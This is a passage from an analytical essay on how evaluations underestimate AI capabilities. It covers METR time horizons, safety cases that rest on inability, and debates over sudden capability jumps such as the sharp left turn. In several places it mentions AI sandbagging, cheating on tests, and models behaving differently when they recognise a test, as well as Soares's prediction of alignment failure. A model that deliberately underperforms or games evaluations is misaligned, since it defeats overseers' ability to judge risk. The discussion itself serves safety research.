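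A shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain the low workplace figures. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents was worth $2,400 a day at public prices, and use at the 90th percentile was worth $23,000. The kind of work matters more. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded in 79% of cases at watching training runs for problems, but in only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise since March doesn't measure only the agents' improvement. If people give an agent harder tasks as it gets better, its success rate can stay level while its ability grows.

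A workplace is also just one setting, so models that fail at OpenAI might still succeed at the same work with clearer instructions or a better scaffold, though OpenAI's staff should be better than most at finding such improvements. The low figures do not make the test results false either. A model that completes a ten-hour test task can do that task under test conditions, but it is a mistake to assume that it could replace a colleague for ten hours.

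### What METR makes of its own horizons

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR researcher Cotra advises against taking literally the organisation's estimate that Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so the interval covers about two years of progress.

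The main difficulty was a shortage of hard tasks. Models had solved most of METR's tasks. Few of the tasks were very long, and METR had often estimated how long those would take a person instead of timing someone. METR (2026) notes in its February progress report that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people 8 hours or less. Once a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks, METR can use them to establish that its horizon is long, but not to measure it.

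Equal steps on the horizon scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks. Among tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

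METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One asks the model to design a new test of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is much harder to apply to such work than to coding and mathematics. A set of only checkable tasks will therefore tend to contain the work that models do best.

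These failures call for the same caution in interpretation as any others, since a model might design a useful test with more guidance. But they make it unsafe to assume that a model with a long horizon on software tasks has an equally long one for research as a whole. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but had not significantly accelerated the whole process.

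### Safety decisions that depend on inability

An employer testing an AI agent wants to know how often it will succeed in ordinary use, and may reject one that fails at 65% of long tasks. A safety team has to consider the best result users could get, because someone with a harmful purpose may need only one success. If each attempt has an independent 35% chance of working, five attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one success, though the person must recognise it to use it. A single ordinary test score can therefore badly understate the best result users could get.

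Developers can respond by leaving a margin below the limit. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards once a model can complete 50% of a set of dangerous tasks, and its new model scores 35% at the usual budget. If a larger budget adds 12 points, the average gain on FrontierMath, the model reaches 47% and stays below the limit. If it adds 23 points, one spread above that average, the model reaches 58%. The developer cannot know whether the model would exceed the limit without testing it at the larger budget, so the cautious choice is to add the safeguards now.

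Any margin also shrinks after release as users find better prompts and scaffolds. If a model scores 47% on a thorough test and these improvements add one percentage point a month, it will reach 50% in three months. The developer should retest before then, and sooner if someone publishes a much better scaffold. By then, recalling the model may be difficult, and it will be impossible if the weights are public.

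Some assessments already cover more than a single score. When METR assessed GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it also considered the risk from models that might soon follow (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). It asked OpenAI a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading, and used AI to search the model's reasoning for signs of cheating or deliberate failure. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an argument by Anthropic that automated AI research carried little risk of catastrophe. The argument applied only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, so a stronger model needs a new one.

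Anthropic later argued that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against the company's intentions. METR examined that claim in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to give the models good aims, and it was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

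An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited depends heavily on negative results. Finding that the model can do more than its tests had shown removes much of the case for safety, though it would be less alarming if good safeguards were the main reason for confidence. The workplace figures give the argument some support, because an agent that fails at half of its three-hour tasks would probably struggle to carry out a long and secret plan. But those agents were working on ordinary research, and a plan that allows many attempts might not need a reliable agent. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

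### Better reports and more expensive tests

Better reporting is the easiest remedy. *Frontier Lag* proposes a 13-item checklist for papers that test models. Journals would enforce it, and funders would make it a condition of their grants. Authors would have to give details such as the exact model and its settings. This would take little time, and it would stop readers from mistaking a test without tools for a test of everything the model can do. Better reporting would not improve the test itself, so *Frontier Lag* also proposes that funders pay for access to leading models. Cost may be one reason researchers use weaker ones.

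Testing over a wide range of token budgets costs more. The institute's Humanity's Last Exam experiment involved 1,000 runs for each model. Raising the budget from the usual 64,000 tokens per run to 5 million would raise the maximum total from 64 million tokens to 5 billion. If a million tokens cost a dollar on average, the maximum bill would rise from $64 to $5,000. The five main tests together could use about 55 billion tokens for each model, although most runs stopped well before their limit.

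Testers could save many tokens by recording why each run ended. A run that succeeded early needs no more tokens, and a model that keeps repeating itself is more likely to need a different scaffold than more tokens. Only runs that used up their token allowance need a larger one in the same setting. On SWE-Bench Pro, that would have been about one in a hundred failed runs.

Harder tasks cost money even before a model attempts them, because people have to complete them first. If three specialists each spend 40 hours on a task at $100 an hour, timing it costs $12,000, and timing 50 such tasks costs $600,000. Guessing the times is much cheaper, but it brings back the uncertainty that Cotra describes. Open-ended tasks also need experts to judge every answer, so testing each new model adds to the cost.

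Workplace records avoid some of these costs, since people are doing the work anyway. But only the companies hold them, and each can choose what to count as a success. Naam complains that Anthropic has released less detailed data than OpenAI, and that it had METR remove the most persuasive evidence from a report on its research. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies regularly publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up their research, though according to EconoTimes it gave no date for its own next update.

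## Whether the human case gives reason to expect sudden jumps in AI

If one test can miss much of what a model can do, a change in tools or budget might bring out a lot of ability at once. The history of farming looks like a precedent for this. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Human brains changed little during the long wait before farming.
2. Human achievement rose sharply once conditions changed.
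3. AI models also have abilities that they do not show under their usual conditions.
4. The conditions in which people use AI can change quickly.
5. AI could therefore become much more capable in a short time without any new training.

The first step is fairly safe to assume for the past 60,000 years but doubtful before that, and a change in climate probably explains part of the second. The third is true, because a model with the same weights often scores much higher with a better prompt, better tools or a larger budget. The fourth is true of software at least, since a company can send a new scaffold to all its customers overnight. But the conclusion also requires that the hidden ability be large and that the new conditions bring it out. Even then, a large gain could arrive gradually through many small improvements.

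According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, however, the economist Robin Hanson argued in 2008 that AI would arrive gradually, like the Agricultural Revolution, as people improved one technology after another over decades or centuries. Even the fastest transition to farming took about 4,000 years, or 200 generations. Nobody who lived through it would have noticed a jump, though it looks sudden on a chart that covers 300,000 years.

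### The sharp left turn

The best-known argument for sudden AI progress based on human history concerns the rise of our species as a whole. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicts that some AI will begin to do well far outside the situations it was trained for, and will master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without being trained specifically for its most impressive feats. He calls this a "sharp left turn" and expects the AI's alignment, the match between its aims and what its developers intended, to fail at the same time.

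Both halves of the prediction rest on a comparison with natural selection. People reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering, so their abilities extended far beyond the tasks they were selected for. Selection also favoured whoever left the most descendants, but it did not make people aim to have as many as possible, as their invention of contraception shows.

Soares calls humans the one real example of intelligence being developed, and points out that with machines they fly far faster and higher than any other animal and carry far more cargo. People achieved this without being able to redesign their own brains, so he does not have in mind an AI that rewrites itself.

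Soares's example contains a very long delay, however. People first flew less than 250 years ago, so the sharp rise in those records came almost 300,000 years after our species appeared, and a new kind of brain was not enough to cause it. His prediction is also hard to test. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could AI passing certain levels of ability without a sharp turn, but he cannot specify those levels in advance. Even if he is right that AI will progress suddenly, the sharp turn he predicts could well happen during training, so it would not support the fifth step, which is about gains without training.

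### A bottleneck that AI training may not share

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human jump had a specific cause, and that AI developers have already dealt with it. Almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only slow genetic changes build up across generations. Culture allowed people to pass on some of what they learned. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while the genes change once. If only one part in 10,000 of that learning enters the culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

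AI developers waste much less because they put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result. They train each new model from scratch, but it uses so much more computing power than the last one that reusing the old work would add little. If each model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used about 11% as much as the newest. Pope therefore sees no untapped factor of a billion in AI development.

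He does think that AI could advance very fast in other ways, for example if AI systems do AI research or seek out their own training data. Coding agents already do part of the research at the leading companies. But people can study both processes directly, without comparing them to human evolution. In a comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he rejects the comparison both as evidence for a sharp left turn in AI and as a guide to other aspects of AI development.

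Another of Pope's points weakens the five steps more. He compares a training run with a human lifetime. An ice-age forager and a modern accountant have similar genes but learned from different surroundings, so they are like two models that the same program trained on different data. The first farmers had grown up among people who already planted and stored grain, rather than being adult foragers moved to a better climate.

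The human case therefore suggests that the same training method can produce a far more capable system from better training material. It provides very little evidence for the fifth step, which is about a finished model whose weights stay the same. Using it to support that step confuses the capacity to learn a skill with a skill already learned, like treating an infant without a piano as a pianist without one.

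### Can a finished model have a culture?

Adults go on learning, though, and they write things down. Jan Kulveit, in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, suggests explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new chat and checking whether the model retains it, which it does not. So AI did have a bottleneck like the one Pope describes, but it lay in how people used the models, because whatever a model worked out in a session was lost when the session ended. Many scaffolds now save notes and programs that later sessions can read. A model that got steadily better this way, with the same weights, would be a real counterpart to culture and would fit the fifth step. The gain is limited because reading notes uses up the inference budget and the model may fail to detect which of its old notes are wrong.

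Kulveit mainly objects that Pope's account of human history is too confident. Other animals also pass on what they have learned, by teaching and imitation, and some leave their young an altered environment, such as a beaver dam. About a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain respond both when the monkey makes a hand movement and when it sees another make it. Kulveit takes this as a sign that monkeys have plenty of capacity for imitation. If the means of passing on knowledge already existed, a lack of them can't explain why culture took off so late.

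Perhaps people had yet to make a particular discovery that they could pass on. Kulveit imagines a 128-bit spell that makes anyone who repeats it without error 50% better at surviving and reproducing. Any ape could learn it in a moment, but no ape knows it. Progress would be flat until someone stumbled on the spell, and very fast afterwards. Symbolic language may have been a discovery of this kind.

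One reader replied that beaver dams and imitation carry hardly any general knowledge about the world, so language made the difference on either account. That may be right, but it doesn't refute Kulveit's conclusion. Nobody knows whether humans became able to pass on more information or had better information to pass on, and the second would make sudden jumps more likely. This uncertainty also weakens Soares's argument, which relies on the human jump as evidence.

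### Ideas, judgement and accumulation

Byrnes (2025) argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that progress requires people to pass on ideas, select the good ones, and build new ones on top of those without limit. For example, a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even with no new data from outside. Byrnes says that Pope deals with only the first of these three requirements.

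Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, so he offers a different one. In it, an intelligent designer called Ev creates the human brain 100,000 years ago, tests it in Africa, and then leaves the design unchanged for 5,000 generations. When she returns, she finds video games, weight-loss drugs and birth control, none of which she planned for. Byrnes expects she would be even more surprised after another 100,000 years away, so he does not accept that culture was a one-time gain.

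The story illustrates a distinction missing from the five steps, between a learning system's potential and a trained model's. Ev's design lets people do far more than she saw in her tests, so a good learning system can have enormous potential that tests don't reveal. But each of those 5,000 generations learned from scratch, so in AI terms the potential was in the training program, not in any trained model.

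In January 2025 Byrnes thought that the AI models then on sale did not combine the three ingredients to any significant degree, because what they worked out lasted only one session unless it was used in further training. As an illustration, he wrote that AI had not yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own, but 20 months later OpenAI's agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof. Those agents proposed ideas and built on the best ones, so all three ingredients were present, although people did some of the selecting.

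Mathematics is a favourable case because a computer can check a finished proof. Byrnes is more interested in economics, philosophy or running a business, where someone has to judge whether an idea makes sense before any test can settle it. He expects AI to acquire that judgement in every field eventually. He bets that the change will be more gradual than a single training run and may take a couple of years. He thinks it may well come from a better learning algorithm, which would again mean a new system rather than an old one in better conditions.

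### What was evolution selecting for?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher quoted in Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, gave a different reason in 2018 for not expecting AI to repeat the human jump. Natural selection favored chimpanzees that survived and bred, but hardly favored skill at designing tools or building up culture. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at both may therefore have gone unselected. When circumstances changed and those skills began to improve reproductive success, progress on them was rapid. AI developers, however, select for usefulness all the time, so Christiano expects them to pick up simple improvements as they go, which would keep progress fairly smooth.

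A smooth transition could still be fast. Christiano calls a transition gradual if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be far faster than any in economic history.

Ngo gives roughly 50% odds that simple changes could have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. He gives only about 30% odds that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI, because whole fields can overlook good ideas. After Minsky and Papert criticised early neural networks in *Perceptrons*, for example, AI researchers largely dismissed the approach that now underlies language models. Developers also understand little of what goes on inside a network, and they may train it for what is easy to measure instead of what they want. If an overlooked idea makes better use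 of computing power, finding it later produces a bigger jump, because more computing power is available by then.

The history of prompting supports Ngo on this point. Until 2022, developers overlooked an improvement as simple as adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt. But they then adopted it quickly and trained the behaviour into their models, so the oversight did not last long.

Ngo also describes a way for small improvements to have large effects. If learners copy a skill correctly 90% of the time, it passes through an average of ten people before someone gets it wrong. At 95%, it passes through twenty. Long tasks for AI agents follow the same arithmetic. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time finishes the whole job in 11% of its attempts. At 95% a step, it finishes 60%. Better tools could gradually raise the reliability of each step, and customers would see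 a sudden gain in usefulness, with an agent going from nearly useless to fairly dependable within a year or so. This is the best case for taking the fourth and fifth steps of the argument seriously, and it doesn't depend on a comparison with early humans.

### Did the ice age hold back a human takeoff?

Some people doubt that there was a long wait. In one online exchange, a participant assumed that a species builds a civilisation as soon as it becomes clever enough, which would make humans roughly the least intelligent species that could have done it. On this view, people had little or no unused capacity.

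Another participant objected that at least ten groups with no contact took up farming within a few thousand years of one another, after people had lived in the Fertile Crescent for 40,000 years or more. A change in climate is a more plausible cause than a simultaneous rise in intelligence, and if climate was the cause, people must already have had the intelligence to farm.

The reply was that even if ice-age conditions blocked farming completely, they covered only about 1.5% of the time humans took to evolve from their common ancestor with chimpanzees. The last ice age began about 115,000 years ago, while the two lines separated about 7 million years ago. If people had been intelligent enough to farm long before the ice age, they should have started before it began. The objector accepted that this needed explaining and offered two possibilities. People 115,000 years ago may not have been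 quite intelligent enough, or the direction or strength of selection may have changed during the ice age, perhaps when the population was very small.

An earlier forum post, *How minimal is our intelligence?* (2012), addresses the same question for the previous warm period and argues that intelligence was not the obstacle. It proposes that people depended on fish from central African lakes and rivers for a fatty acid that growing brains need, until a genetic change about 80,000 years ago let them make it from other food. This fits the fossil evidence poorly, because people were living at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, far from those lakes and rivers, 300,000 years ago.

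The two sides of the exchange disagree less than they seem to. A delay of 100,000 years is very short on an evolutionary timescale, but it is about nine times as long as people have farmed. The delay's shortness in evolutionary terms is enough to support the second step of the argument. It doesn't help predict timing, because even someone certain that human brains were ready could not have said whether farming would begin in 1,000 years or in 50,000.

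A reader of Kulveit's essay called the start of farming a better candidate for a sharp left turn than the origin of *Homo sapiens*, whose technology at first improved only a little. If that is right, the best human precedent for a sudden jump came long after the brain it depended on. But the same reader thought the brain had been reorganising for much of that time, and in that case the jump followed changes to the system itself as well as to its environment.

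### How models differ from foragers

Nobody in the Pleistocene could change the climate, but AI developers deliberately look for conditions that make their models perform better. They find many of the easy gains within months, which leaves less for a later discovery to add. This makes a large jump less likely, but mainly in areas where developers have a reason to look. Programming earns AI companies a lot of money, and thousands of people work on scaffolds for it. Far fewer work on scaffolds for archaeologists or small shop owners, so bigger gains may remain there.

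The rapid replacement of AI models also counts against a jump. People had at least 48,500 years between leaving Africa and starting the first farms, whereas a leading model has perhaps half a year before a better one replaces it. Most users will never learn what the old model could have done with the following year's tools. But a weakness in how people use models can persist from one model to the next. If every new model has the same untapped ability, discovering how to use it will improve the performance of them all.

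If a pause in AI development stopped companies from training new models, people would still have years to find better ways of using the existing ones, and capabilities would keep rising for some time. A pause timed by evaluations that test models in a fixed setting would therefore come too late.

AI systems can write their own tools, as GPT-5.4-mini did when it wrote scaffolds for itself, and this makes rapid gains more likely. Foragers also made their own tools, so the difference is how quickly a good tool spreads. A useful program can reach every copy of a model on the day someone publishes it, whereas farming took about 4,000 years to spread from Southwest Asia to the Atlantic.

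Researchers can repeat an experiment on a model but not on the early Holocene. If the new tool already exists and someone runs the experiment, a model's gain from new conditions is less likely to surprise anyone, though the gain is no smaller.

Finally, developers can train models to suit new conditions. After a few thousand years of planting and harvesting, wheat suited farmers much better than its wild ancestor had, and a developer can change a model in a similar way between releases. The total gain from a new tool is then larger and comes sooner, but the part that comes from training does not support the fifth step. Evidence is also lost, because once the newest models have learned to work in a certain scaffold, few people check how much it would have helped the old ones.

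### The 2025 argument about an overhang

AI safety researchers argued online in 2025 over how much undiscovered ability today's models have, which is a question about the third step. One researcher, who had studied models with published weights, claimed that companies were racing to build the next generation before they understood the current one, leaving a large and invisible elicitation overhang. A model could then be far past the limits in safety policies by the time anyone noticed. The researcher added that people tend to treat unknown abilities as if they did not exist.

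A critic thought the overhang had shrunk or stayed level since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning had already brought out the abilities that were easiest to reach. Untidy real-world work might be an exception. To put a rough upper limit on the overhang there, the critic suggested assuming that better elicitation could make models as good at untidy work as they are at the kinds of task they train on. Spending far more on each answer might give a user the capabilities of models 6 to 12 months in the future, but few would pay that much.

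Others compared the effect of scaffolds with that of new models. Claude Opus 4 solved 67% of a set of software problems with only a tool for running commands, and 74% with a fuller setup. METR put a lot of work into scaffolds for its own tests, and they outperformed many commercial scaffolds of the time. Even so, METR gained less from this work than it would have from waiting six months for AI companies to improve their further training.

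That is the most useful evidence in the exchange, and it goes against the fifth step, because changing the weights had a larger effect than changing the conditions over the same six months. This result comes from programming and similar tasks, where developers had already tried hardest, so it may not hold elsewhere. One participant blamed poor elicitation for most of the blunders AI agents made while running a simulated vending-machine business, and saw such errors much less often in Claude Code. Another answered that models might be worse at that kind of work than at programming.

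Another worry was that the overhang might grow. Current methods of eliciting capabilities would probably fail on a sufficiently advanced system, and they could fail gradually, even if the model wasn't deliberately hiding anything. A tester would then see slightly disappointing scores and have no obvious reason to distrust them.

The critics asked for an example of a useful task that current models could do with better elicitation but had not yet done. The first researcher replied that people had learned a great deal about using models over the previous three years and would learn more over the next three, whether or not anyone could name an example now. Both have a point, but an overhang that nobody can describe is hard to distinguish from one that does not exist. One participant suggested a better question, which was whether the top models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago could perform at today's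 level with the best elicitation.

### Retesting an old model

A tester could answer that by storing a model's weights and testing it again every year with the newest tools, scaffolds and budgets. She would also need to run the newest model in the old conditions, because better tools may help a strong model more than a weak one. Suppose she gets these scores on the same tasks:

| | Conditions of 2026 | Conditions of 2028 |
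|---|---|---|
| Model released in 2026 | 30% | 45% |
| Model released in 2028 | 60% | 85% |

The total gain is 55 points. The new conditions add 15 points to the old model's score and 25 to the new one's, an average of 20. Changing the model adds 30 points in the old conditions and 40 in the new ones, an average of 35. Conditions therefore account for about 36% of the gain. Even in the new conditions, the old model scores 15 points lower than the new model does in the old conditions.

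The five-step argument predicts that old models will keep improving, and that some will catch up with successors released years later. The strongest evidence for it would be a steep rise in old models' performance within one year, on many unrelated tasks, after a single new tool appeared. If old models improve for a few months after release and then level off far below their successors, the argument overestimates their latent capability. The critic's estimate from 2025 can be tested the same way. If a very large budget is worth 6 to 12 months of progress, an old model should match models released up to a year after it, but few released later.

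The tester would have to keep the tasks secret, because a search tool could find answers published since the first test. Someone would also have to adapt the scaffold to the old model each year, since a scaffold built for newer models may suit it badly. And the scaffold must not do the model's work for it, as the one that GPT-5.5 wrote for GPT-5.4-mini mostly did. The tester could detect this by running an even weaker model in the same scaffold.

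Nobody seems to have published a series of such retests over several years. The UK AI Security Institute came closest when it gave models from 2025 much larger budgets than usual. The oldest models levelled off early in mathematics, which suggests that older models have less to gain from new conditions than newer ones. But the institute used only one scaffold, and its models were less than a year apart. A longer series would be easiest to run on models with published weights, because a company can withdraw any other model before it can be retested.
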